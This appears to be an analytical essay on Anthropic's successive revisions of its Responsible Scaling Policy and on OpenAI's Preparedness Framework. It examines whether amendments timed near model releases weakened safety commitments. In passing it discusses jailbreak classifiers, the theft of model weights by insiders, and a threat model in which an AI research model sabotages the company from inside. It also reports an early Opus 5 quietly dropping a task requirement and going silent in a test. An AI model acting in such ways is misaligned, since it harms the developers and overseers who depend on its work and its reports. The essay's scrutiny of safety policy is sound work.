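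Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the competitive argument more bluntly in remarks to TIME, which Mowshowitz quotes. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist while its rivals found it easier to recruit and raise money. He could imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but had very little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

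Anthropic lists the anti-regulatory climate among the causes of the problem. Karnofsky differed slightly, saying that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known and had not prompted the revision.

### Karnofsky on what the old policy did inside the company

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility. He therefore saw much of the ASL-3 work firsthand.

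He credits the policy most clearly with protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it is supposed to refuse. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as robust to jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because of pressure from the policy.

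Once the filters had been invented, engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partners selling access to the models applied the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Without the policy, Karnofsky thinks, some would have cared about the problem and others would not, and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

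His verdict on security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster and concentrate on protecting model weights. One result was controls on how much data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to copy out something as large as a model. Karnofsky considers the controls a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of threats. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, a standard he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the data controls.

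Anthropic's duty to explain itself also had an effect. The company wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Later, when someone proposed exempting something from the filters or changing how they worked, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to justify it in the next update.

Karnofsky also described the policy's "daily costs." The goals for ASL-4 were so remote that staff could either try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but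 he did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky is an interested witness because he spent a year pressing for the revision. One commenter under his post objected that he also has a financial interest in the company through his marriage. Someone who wanted the policy changed would be expected to complain about distortion, although publishing that his employer's risk assessments were under such pressure was probably uncomfortable. He is more persuasive when he credits the policy for the jailbreak work, since this favours the document he was replacing. Anthropic likewise says that it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard.

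Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He hopes the Roadmap will work the same way, though his interest may bias even this explanation. If he is right, Anthropic has kept the part of the old policy that changed people's behaviour and removed a threat that had little effect. But employees may have taken the goal seriously partly because missing it could have stopped a launch. The public goal and the threat were both in place while the company built the ASL-3 safeguards, so that episode cannot show which of them mattered.

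### A commitment that shaped conduct and was never expected to stop it

Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy of this kind would make any frontier AI company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. He added that the old policy had not made people sacrifice every other objective to its safety goals, and that he did not wish it had.

This is compatible with his account of the jailbreak work. A promise can change what a company builds, whom it hires and what its staff argue about, even if everyone involved doubts that the company would actually pause. His testimony is the best available evidence that the promise was binding in the middle sense, that it shaped conduct, and it is fairly good evidence. He took part in the work, his account is specific enough for many colleagues to contradict, and he includes effects that he regrets. His testimony does not establish how much Anthropic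 would have done anyway. Anthropic notes that some other companies have introduced similar filters against biological weapons, so it might have built weaker ones without the policy. However, Anthropic believes that its example encouraged the other companies.

The pressure over thresholds is evidence that the commitment was binding in the weakest sense, meaning that a breach would have hurt Anthropic. If the promise had been empty, Anthropic could have declared a threshold crossed and carried on as before. Karnofsky's description implies that the company could not easily do this. It would then have had to pause, find grounds to invoke the escape clause, rewrite the policy in a hurry or openly break it.

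That pressure also weakened the promise, because Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed a threshold. The more damaging a positive finding would be, the stronger the temptation to avoid one. Williams and Freund treat this as one of the company's two main justifications for the revision. The argument has some force, but it would apply to any if-then commitment in which the developer judges its own models, and the developer could equally respond by letting someone else judge them. Karnofsky said Anthropic did not yet require regular outside review because such review is high-stakes and experimental, and few organisations are clearly qualified and free of conflicts of interest. He said Anthropic was already trying to arrange it voluntarily.

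The record gives much less support to the claim that the commitment was binding in the strongest sense, meaning that the company kept it when doing so was burdensome. Anthropic did meet the ASL-3 requirements in May 2025, which took real work, but it says it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It had not yet faced the requirements that might have forced a long pause. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic removed the commitment before reaching them.

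Critics who say Anthropic rewrote its policy before it could constrain the company are therefore right about the timing. Anthropic itself says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The two sides disagree about whether this was a betrayal or a sensible precaution. Anthropic never faced a situation in which keeping the promise would have required a substantial sacrifice, and the people best placed to predict its choice did not expect it to keep its word.

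### Why Anthropic did not wait to use the escape clause

Anthropic could have kept version 2.2 until a less careful competitor forced it to act, and then invoked the footnote. When readers raised this option with Karnofsky, he said waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it.

His first objection was practical. The company wanted to start work on the goals in its Roadmap, which it had chosen because they were ambitious but achievable. The old policy set different goals, based on what would make the risks very low. Keeping it would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and management would have had to tell them loudly not to follow the official policy.

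Karnofsky also doubted that the clause would work as its supporters expected. They imagined that when a safety-minded company announced it was going ahead with dangerous models because others had, the public would be alarmed and governments would respond. He thought it more likely that nobody would act, because the company would be unable to show that the risks were low long before it could convince others that they were high. Other developers would then learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and that even an official warning would be ignored. Critics of version 3.0 could reply that an early revision may also teach developers that they can scrap inconvenient commitments. An early revision would at least leave the company able to issue the warning later.

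The texts show another obstacle to using the footnote. It applied only if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. In version 3.0 Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It would have been difficult to write that while claiming the exemption. The general power to amend the policy had no such condition, so Anthropic could use it before any competitor had passed a threshold without safeguards, and without first declaring that AI systems posed a serious risk.

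Williams and Freund see a different problem with waiting. The clause was based on the idea that Anthropic would add little to a risk others had already created, so a company that wanted to use it would have an incentive to understate its own contribution. They preferred an open change with compensating measures. The incentive remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic may still argue in a Risk Report that its contribution is small, though it needs more approvals if that argument is important to its decision.

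### The dispute over who relied on the promise

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to the mast, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member using the same image to describe the approach the company was leaving behind. The remaining dispute is about how people came to believe that Anthropic had bound itself and what they did as a result.

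Oliver Habryka's account of his conversations with Anthropic employees is the most detailed. He had been questioning them about an earlier understanding that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that in almost every conversation they contrasted that vague understanding with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some told him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Karnofsky considered this requirement impossible to meet in time. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from his complaint, and says that none of the employees he spoke to described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

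In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described how Anthropic may have benefited from this impression. He said that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped attract investors. He wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

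Drake Thomas, replying as an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He expected that some people had used the policy to dismiss critics, although he thought the best-known example was unfair. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but believed that the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying that the early commitments were supposed to make governments more likely to write similar rules into law by showing that the commitments worked. He declined to discuss fundraising.

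Thomas's concession about recruitment carries weight, since he had little reason to volunteer it. Karnofsky's complaint that he had seen few specifics also has some force, because the critics describe what employees said in much more detail than which decisions people would have made differently. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says employees gave him first the promise about the frontier, and later the policy, as reasons to worry less. His account shows how the company's staff used both to reassure him, but not what he gave up in return.

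Habryka's larger claim about reliance is that, around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between pressing governments to slow development directly and building a system of tests and conditional commitments. He estimates that roughly 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding moved to the second. Another participant thought he had overstated this, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for a direct slowdown, in which case pushing for one would have achieved little. There is no way to test what it would have achieved. But if even a modest part of the effort spent on tests and commitments depended on believing that companies would pause, the harm from a mistaken belief extended well beyond Anthropic's own recruits.

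The dates make the complaint stronger. Thomas knew of discussions about something like the new approach in January 2025, and these were widely accessible to staff. Karnofsky began pushing for the approach a month later. In May, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which kept the general promise and included the statement that the safeguards were achievable. For the rest of the year, an employee could have known that the commitment might not last, while an outsider who read the updated policy before accepting a job offer would have had much less reason to suspect it. The public was notified only at the end of a process that had lasted a year. This doesn't show bad faith, since a company can debate a change for a long time without deciding on it, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the revision very shortly before its release.

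### Outside assessments of the exchange

Few of the critics thought Anthropic should have kept the promise merely because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks stopping because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. He thinks Anthropic was right to drop the promise but should still be held accountable for breaking it. Mowshowitz took a similar position. He suspects Anthropic will use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead regardless of the risk, but promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

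Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the loss of the commitment troubled them less than it troubled others. They particularly welcomed the Risk Reports because a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside can use it, and no other frontier developer explained its decisions about such models in a structured way.

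They still thought the old commitment had an effect. Because of it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They suggested some unilateral promises that would have been easy to make, such as minimum staffing for the work in the Roadmap, or a board vote before the company deploys a model above a certain capability level. A competitive race does not explain why Anthropic left those out.

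It is uncertain whether the new arrangement will drive as much work as the old one. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions if it no longer faces the possibility of having to stop. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews will be enough to motivate the work, and he thinks people try harder when a target is within reach. He compares them to a runner, who will run faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

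Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read an early draft. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that he told TIME Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared for the catastrophic risks from AI. He liked the emphasis on public reports and a roadmap that outsiders could check, but was concerned about losing thresholds that could temporarily halt development. In other passages from TIME, quoted by Mowshowitz, Painter warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

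## Anthropic amends requirements close to model releases

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment before any model had tested it. It made several other amendments to its policy within days or weeks of a model release, as the preemptive-cover explanation predicts.

| Amendment | Requirement changed | Release that followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 days |
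| Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Define the next safety level in advance | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 days |
| Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Protect model weights against insiders | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Version 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A few days |
| Version 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 days |
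| Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research; scope of Risk Reports | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 16 days |

A short gap between an amendment and a release proves little by itself. Anthropic released a model roughly every four weeks in the first seven months of 2026, and at that pace an amendment on a random date has about an even chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Staff are also likely to notice a badly drafted requirement when they have to certify that a new model meets it, so honest corrections may cluster before releases. A more informative test is whether the release would have breached the old text.

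### October 2024: pausing becomes a last resort

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2 replaced this with a less strict procedure, which version 2.2 kept. Anthropic had to act promptly, but it could rely on interim measures and had to pause training only in narrower circumstances.

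In the changelog reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic described version 2.0 as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That description is defensible if the interim measures are as good as the safeguards they replace. But Anthropic's list of changes left out the switch from pausing to interim measures. By Zhu's count, 47 of the 79 material changes in this revision weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

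Anthropic did not need the softer clause for its next release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that model required only the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. The company first released a model under ASL-3 seven months later.

Another change in version 2.0 could have mattered sooner. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic explained that the original threshold was a stopgap while it learnt more about the threats, and that it now believed such abilities did not call for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. If a model had reached that level before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, the first version would have required a pause, but version 2.0 would not have. A company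 honestly correcting a stopgap would probably give this explanation, but a company whose next model was getting close to the threshold could have given it too.

### The lapses that Anthropic reported

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four instances in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the first version.

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
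| Test models every three months | Finished the latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
| Test autonomy with specified placeholder tasks | Changed the tasks without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Draw out a model's full abilities in tests | Left out some basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers | Began tracking such gaps |
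| Leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

Anthropic had already departed from the policy and said so before it made these amendments, so they could not have excused the departures in advance. It could have denied two of the lapses, because by its own account the policy was ambiguous about how to define the testing interval and about the rule on placeholder tasks. Its report therefore suggests that someone at the company had compared its conduct with the policy and thought the differences worth explaining.

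It suggests little more than that. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and a company that admits to being three days late may gain more in credibility than it loses. Admitting that it had released a model without a required safeguard would be far better evidence that Anthropic took the policy seriously even when doing so hurt the company.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the requirement to match what it had done. A short grace period would have covered a three-day delay, but the company doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the three-month cycle had forced teams to test frequently instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. A company could plausibly discover this specific fault by following the rule for a year. Learning from experience explains the change better than a wish to excuse the delay does.

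### March 2025: the promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to define each later level by the time it reached the one before. The ASL-4 definition would include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching those thresholds. The company would then know what to look for before it built a model that might be dangerous in new ways.

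Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic stated in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. But on its web page of policy updates, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned only the new promise to reconsider the thresholds, so someone who read only that page would not have learnt that the company had removed a commitment.

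On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, a journalist accused it of quietly backpedalling. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to version 2.0, which had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist acknowledged that it did, and that a marked-up text linked from the web page discussed the change, but noted that the detailed warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

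The spokesperson's first reply is weak, because the changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under version 2.1, which came five months after the revision the spokesperson cited. The point about thresholds is better, because Anthropic kept part of the original promise. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two.

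Without the amendment, the release of Opus 4 would probably have breached the rest of the commitment. Anthropic could have argued that it had not yet "reached" ASL-3, since it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 definitely crossed the threshold. But that reading would have been strained, because the company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and was already releasing it with them.

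Anthropic's stated reason for the change is sensible but incomplete. A model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research, so measuring both abilities on a single scale is awkward. But this doesn't explain why the company couldn't write separate warning-sign tests for each threshold. If Anthropic had been honestly correcting a mistake, it would probably have kept that part of the promise or explained why it was impractical, so this episode fits preemptive cover fairly well.

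### May 2025: which insiders the security standard covers

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote about the attackers against whom ASL-3 security had to protect model weights. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded two broader groups:

- all state-compromised insiders, including those who are not highly sophisticated;
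- all sophisticated insiders, including those with no connection to a government, such as a skilled engineer who wants to sell the weights.

Anthropic defended the change separately for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. It argued that the danger from biological and chemical weapons came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than through theft. It thought the few employees who could steal the model did not change this risk much. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it saw the main danger as the model itself sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

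The second argument is stronger than the first. A single thief could publish the weights, and any number of people could then use the model without safeguards. If few employees are able to steal the weights, a theft is less likely, but the damage from one would not be limited.

Critics said Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements, and the journalist who had asked about ASL-4 considered this the more significant retreat. The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", but it published a marked-up text before the release and named the excluded groups in both the changelog and its web page.

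Anthropic may have needed the change for the release to comply with its policy. Under version 2.2, it could deploy a model that had crossed the threshold only after implementing the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. The old footnote excluded one kind of insider, which implied that the security standard covered the others. This supported the employees who, according to Karnofsky, wanted ASL-3 security to stop even sophisticated colleagues. If they were right about the standard, Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 in breach of the policy, rely on interim measures, or delay.

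The amendment could still have been honest. Someone working on Anthropic's report on why it met the ASL-3 standard might have noticed that the footnote committed the company to more than anyone had intended, and corrected it before the launch. But management might instead have wanted to avoid an accusation of breach, and the date and new wording would be the same in either case.

The published reasons make it slightly more likely that Anthropic amended the requirements to give itself cover. Anthropic cited no test, incident or other new information it had learnt since October 2024, so it could have made the same argument when it wrote version 2.0. The approaching release best explains why it made the change in May. But the release could have led the company either to seek protection or to read the text more closely, and the public record cannot show which.

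### The 2026 threshold for automated research

After version 3.0, Anthropic had less need to amend its policy before a release, because crossing a threshold no longer obliged it to pause unilaterally. It amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and the latest version listed on its web page is 3.4. Version 3.2 only tightened the policy, by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

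The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies doubling the pace of progress.

The policy illustrates how doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace would mean achieving that gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily do that, because research does not turn into progress at a fixed rate.

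The distinction mattered within days, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that assessment, gives Anthropic's reasons for concluding that the model was below the threshold. One was that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity does not make progress four times as fast. If version 3.0 had meant productivity, the model would apparently have crossed the threshold. But "AI progress" more naturally means progress than productivity, so the change looks like a real clarification, even though it was convenient.

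Version 3.4 made a more important change by adding a condition to the threshold. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if Anthropic saw or expected progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation could plausibly explain much of the difference. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be twice the fastest that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

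Suppose a capability index used to rise by ten points a year. With AI's help it still does, but without that help it would now rise by five, perhaps because human researchers have run out of easy improvements. Under version 3.1, this pace could cross the threshold because it is double what would be expected without AI. Under version 3.4, the index would have to rise by twenty points a year, double its earlier pace.

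Anthropic also changed a second condition, which used to require only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. The company must now think this likely. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This reason is coherent, but the change means that AI systems could be responsible for half of all progress, as in the example, without crossing the threshold.

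### Would Claude Opus 5 have met the old wording?

On Anthropic's evidence, Claude Opus 5 would not have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks published at release, gives two grounds for placing it below the threshold. The first is that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers, a test that version 3.4 left unchanged. The second is that Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Version 3.1 also required a doubling that AI could plausibly explain. Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on the same two grounds, and it considers the two models comparable at AI research.

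Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Opus 5 exceeded the best human results on all but two of the automated tests that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous research ability, so the company no longer relies on those tests. It relies most on its staff's experience with the model. It also uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, but withholds some of them for competitive reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the company was "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing this. Version 3.1 also covered a doubling that Anthropic expected but had not yet observed, while the published findings are mostly about what it had observed.

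Anthropic therefore seems not to have needed the new wording to release Opus 5. If Anthropic made the change so that a release would look compliant, it did so for a later model, and an observer would have to judge that by whether Anthropic ever reports a steady pace that depends heavily on AI.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Version 3.3 may have made more difference. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to obtain and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model crosses it only if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

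Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and another weakening of the policy. Replacing a leading specialist is indeed harder than significantly helping a team. But Anthropic also lowered the damage the weapon must be able to cause, from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model that could replace a specialist only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The revision therefore both weakens and strengthens the policy, although the tougher test of ability probably matters more.

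Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model. Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview below the old threshold in April. If the System Card's conclusion is right, Opus 4.8 was also below that threshold, and its release did not depend on the amendment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, questions the conclusion because Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the relevant tests.

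Both critics also objected that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification in the system card. Anthropic more accurately called it a revision in the policy itself. A company making an honest correction would have no reason to use the milder word in the system card, which more people were likely to read.

The new wording clearly shaped the assessment of Opus 5 in July. Anthropic expected the model to help with many kinds of biological work and to match or surpass experts in some fields. Under the old test, Anthropic would have struggled to deny that such a model could significantly help an expert team, though it could still have denied that the model would help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new test allowed the company to point to ways the model fell short as a substitute for a specialist.

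Its main example was an experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one, it dropped the requirement that the designs distinguish between the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic blamed the model's tendency to get stuck checking its own work.

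Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that a competent user would not let a model sit idle for eight hours and would try again with better instructions. Mahajan, in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the reasoning "deeply flawed". Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on almost every automated test, and Anthropic had not run the slower studies with human participants. Mahajan attributed the missing studies to a lack of time, while Anthropic said they were not run because Opus 5 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5.

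If Opus 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological and chemical uses, but it would not have had to pause. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8, so it might have breached the requirement as originally worded. It could probably have avoided this by using the stricter biological filters it had already built for another model, Claude Fable 5, though these would have blocked more harmless questions. The amendment may therefore have spared Anthropic some inconvenience, but the release probably did not depend on it. In September, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was also below the new threshold, this time "with some uncertainty", and kept the stricter filters.

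### The August Risk Report

Version 3.4 also changed which models a Risk Report has to cover. A report previously had to describe the risks as of its publication date, but it may now describe them as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. The report did not have to cover Opus 5, which Anthropic had released on 24 July, though the old rule would have required it to. This is the clearest case in 2026 of Anthropic doing something that the previous text would have forbidden.

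This amendment is also one of the least troubling. Anthropic gave a specific and believable reason for it, which was to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes, and had already published an assessment of Opus 5 when it released the model. It could have complied with the old rule by adding a section on the model or publishing the report three weeks earlier. Version 3.4 also added a small burden by requiring Anthropic to disclose where it has removed material from a public report.

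That version also reduced who is entitled to read the complete Risk Reports, a change that could matter more in the long run. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them, but Anthropic now only has to show them to 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Other staff will receive a version with minimal redactions. Karnofsky thinks a safety framework depends on employees, and fewer of them will now be able to check whether the company has left out something important.

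## OpenAI loosens its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and sets out to tighten it in 2026

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, while Anthropic has published nine. OpenAI released its first in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a version that loosened several requirements. In August 2026 it announced another rewrite, this time to make the rules stricter. Neither case fits well with the argument that revising a commitment shows it was binding, because in 2025 OpenAI deleted promises it had apparently not been keeping, and in 2026 it had no obvious promise to get out of.

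### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy the model only if the second score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

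The text also made unusually exact promises about testing. OpenAI would fine-tune (further train) versions of a model for the particular misuse it was worried about, then test them without safeguards to show the worst that a determined user could get out of the model. OpenAI would repeat its tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Independent third parties would audit the results. A dedicated Preparedness team would run the tests and send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board.

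### What the 2025 changelog announced

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development too. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

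The changelog openly listed several reductions. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects. It also "deprioritized" the emergency safety drills that the old text had called for at least once a year.

A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

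OpenAI's provision is stricter in some ways than Anthropic's old escape clause, which also covered a competitor that was about to cross a threshold. But it doesn't require the admission or the lobbying that Anthropic's clause did. The promise to remain more protective than the rival adds little protection if the rival has no safeguards. In that case, the main protection is the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition holds.

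The changelog describes the clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the 2023 text had no such exception. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more informative because it says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements and lists the conditions.

The clause gives the argument from revision some support, because a company that expected to ignore its framework would have little reason to draft a careful exception to it. But a company might add an exception because its competitors have one, or to make the policy look more thorough.

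### What the changelog left out

OpenAI introduced its twelve items as "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. It dropped several of the more exact promises of 2023, or made them optional, without listing those changes.

| Promise in 2023 | Text in 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|
| Test versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse | Fine-tuning given as an example of what to do if OpenAI will release the weights | No |
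| Independent audits of test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, and if it is available and feasible | No |
| Continued access for external researchers and governments | No standing promise | No |
| New tests whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before deployment; tests during development if forecasts justify them | No |
| Monthly report from the Preparedness team | No duties for a Preparedness team | No |
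| Safety drills at least once a year | No drills required | Yes |

On fine-tuning, OpenAI wrote in the changelog only that it would "consider a range of techniques" to draw out a model's full abilities. Someone who had not read the 2023 text could easily have taken this for an improvement. Such omissions are common. Zhu, whose collection includes both versions of OpenAI's framework, found that developers did not identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones.

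A footnote in version 2 made a related change. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model (distilling means training a new model to imitate an old one) will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless. But OpenAI might need to test the new version to find out whether its capability has increased.

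The 2025 framework removed the Preparedness team's duties and no longer required OpenAI to have such a team. OpenAI therefore did not breach the framework if it closed the team in August 2026, as reported.

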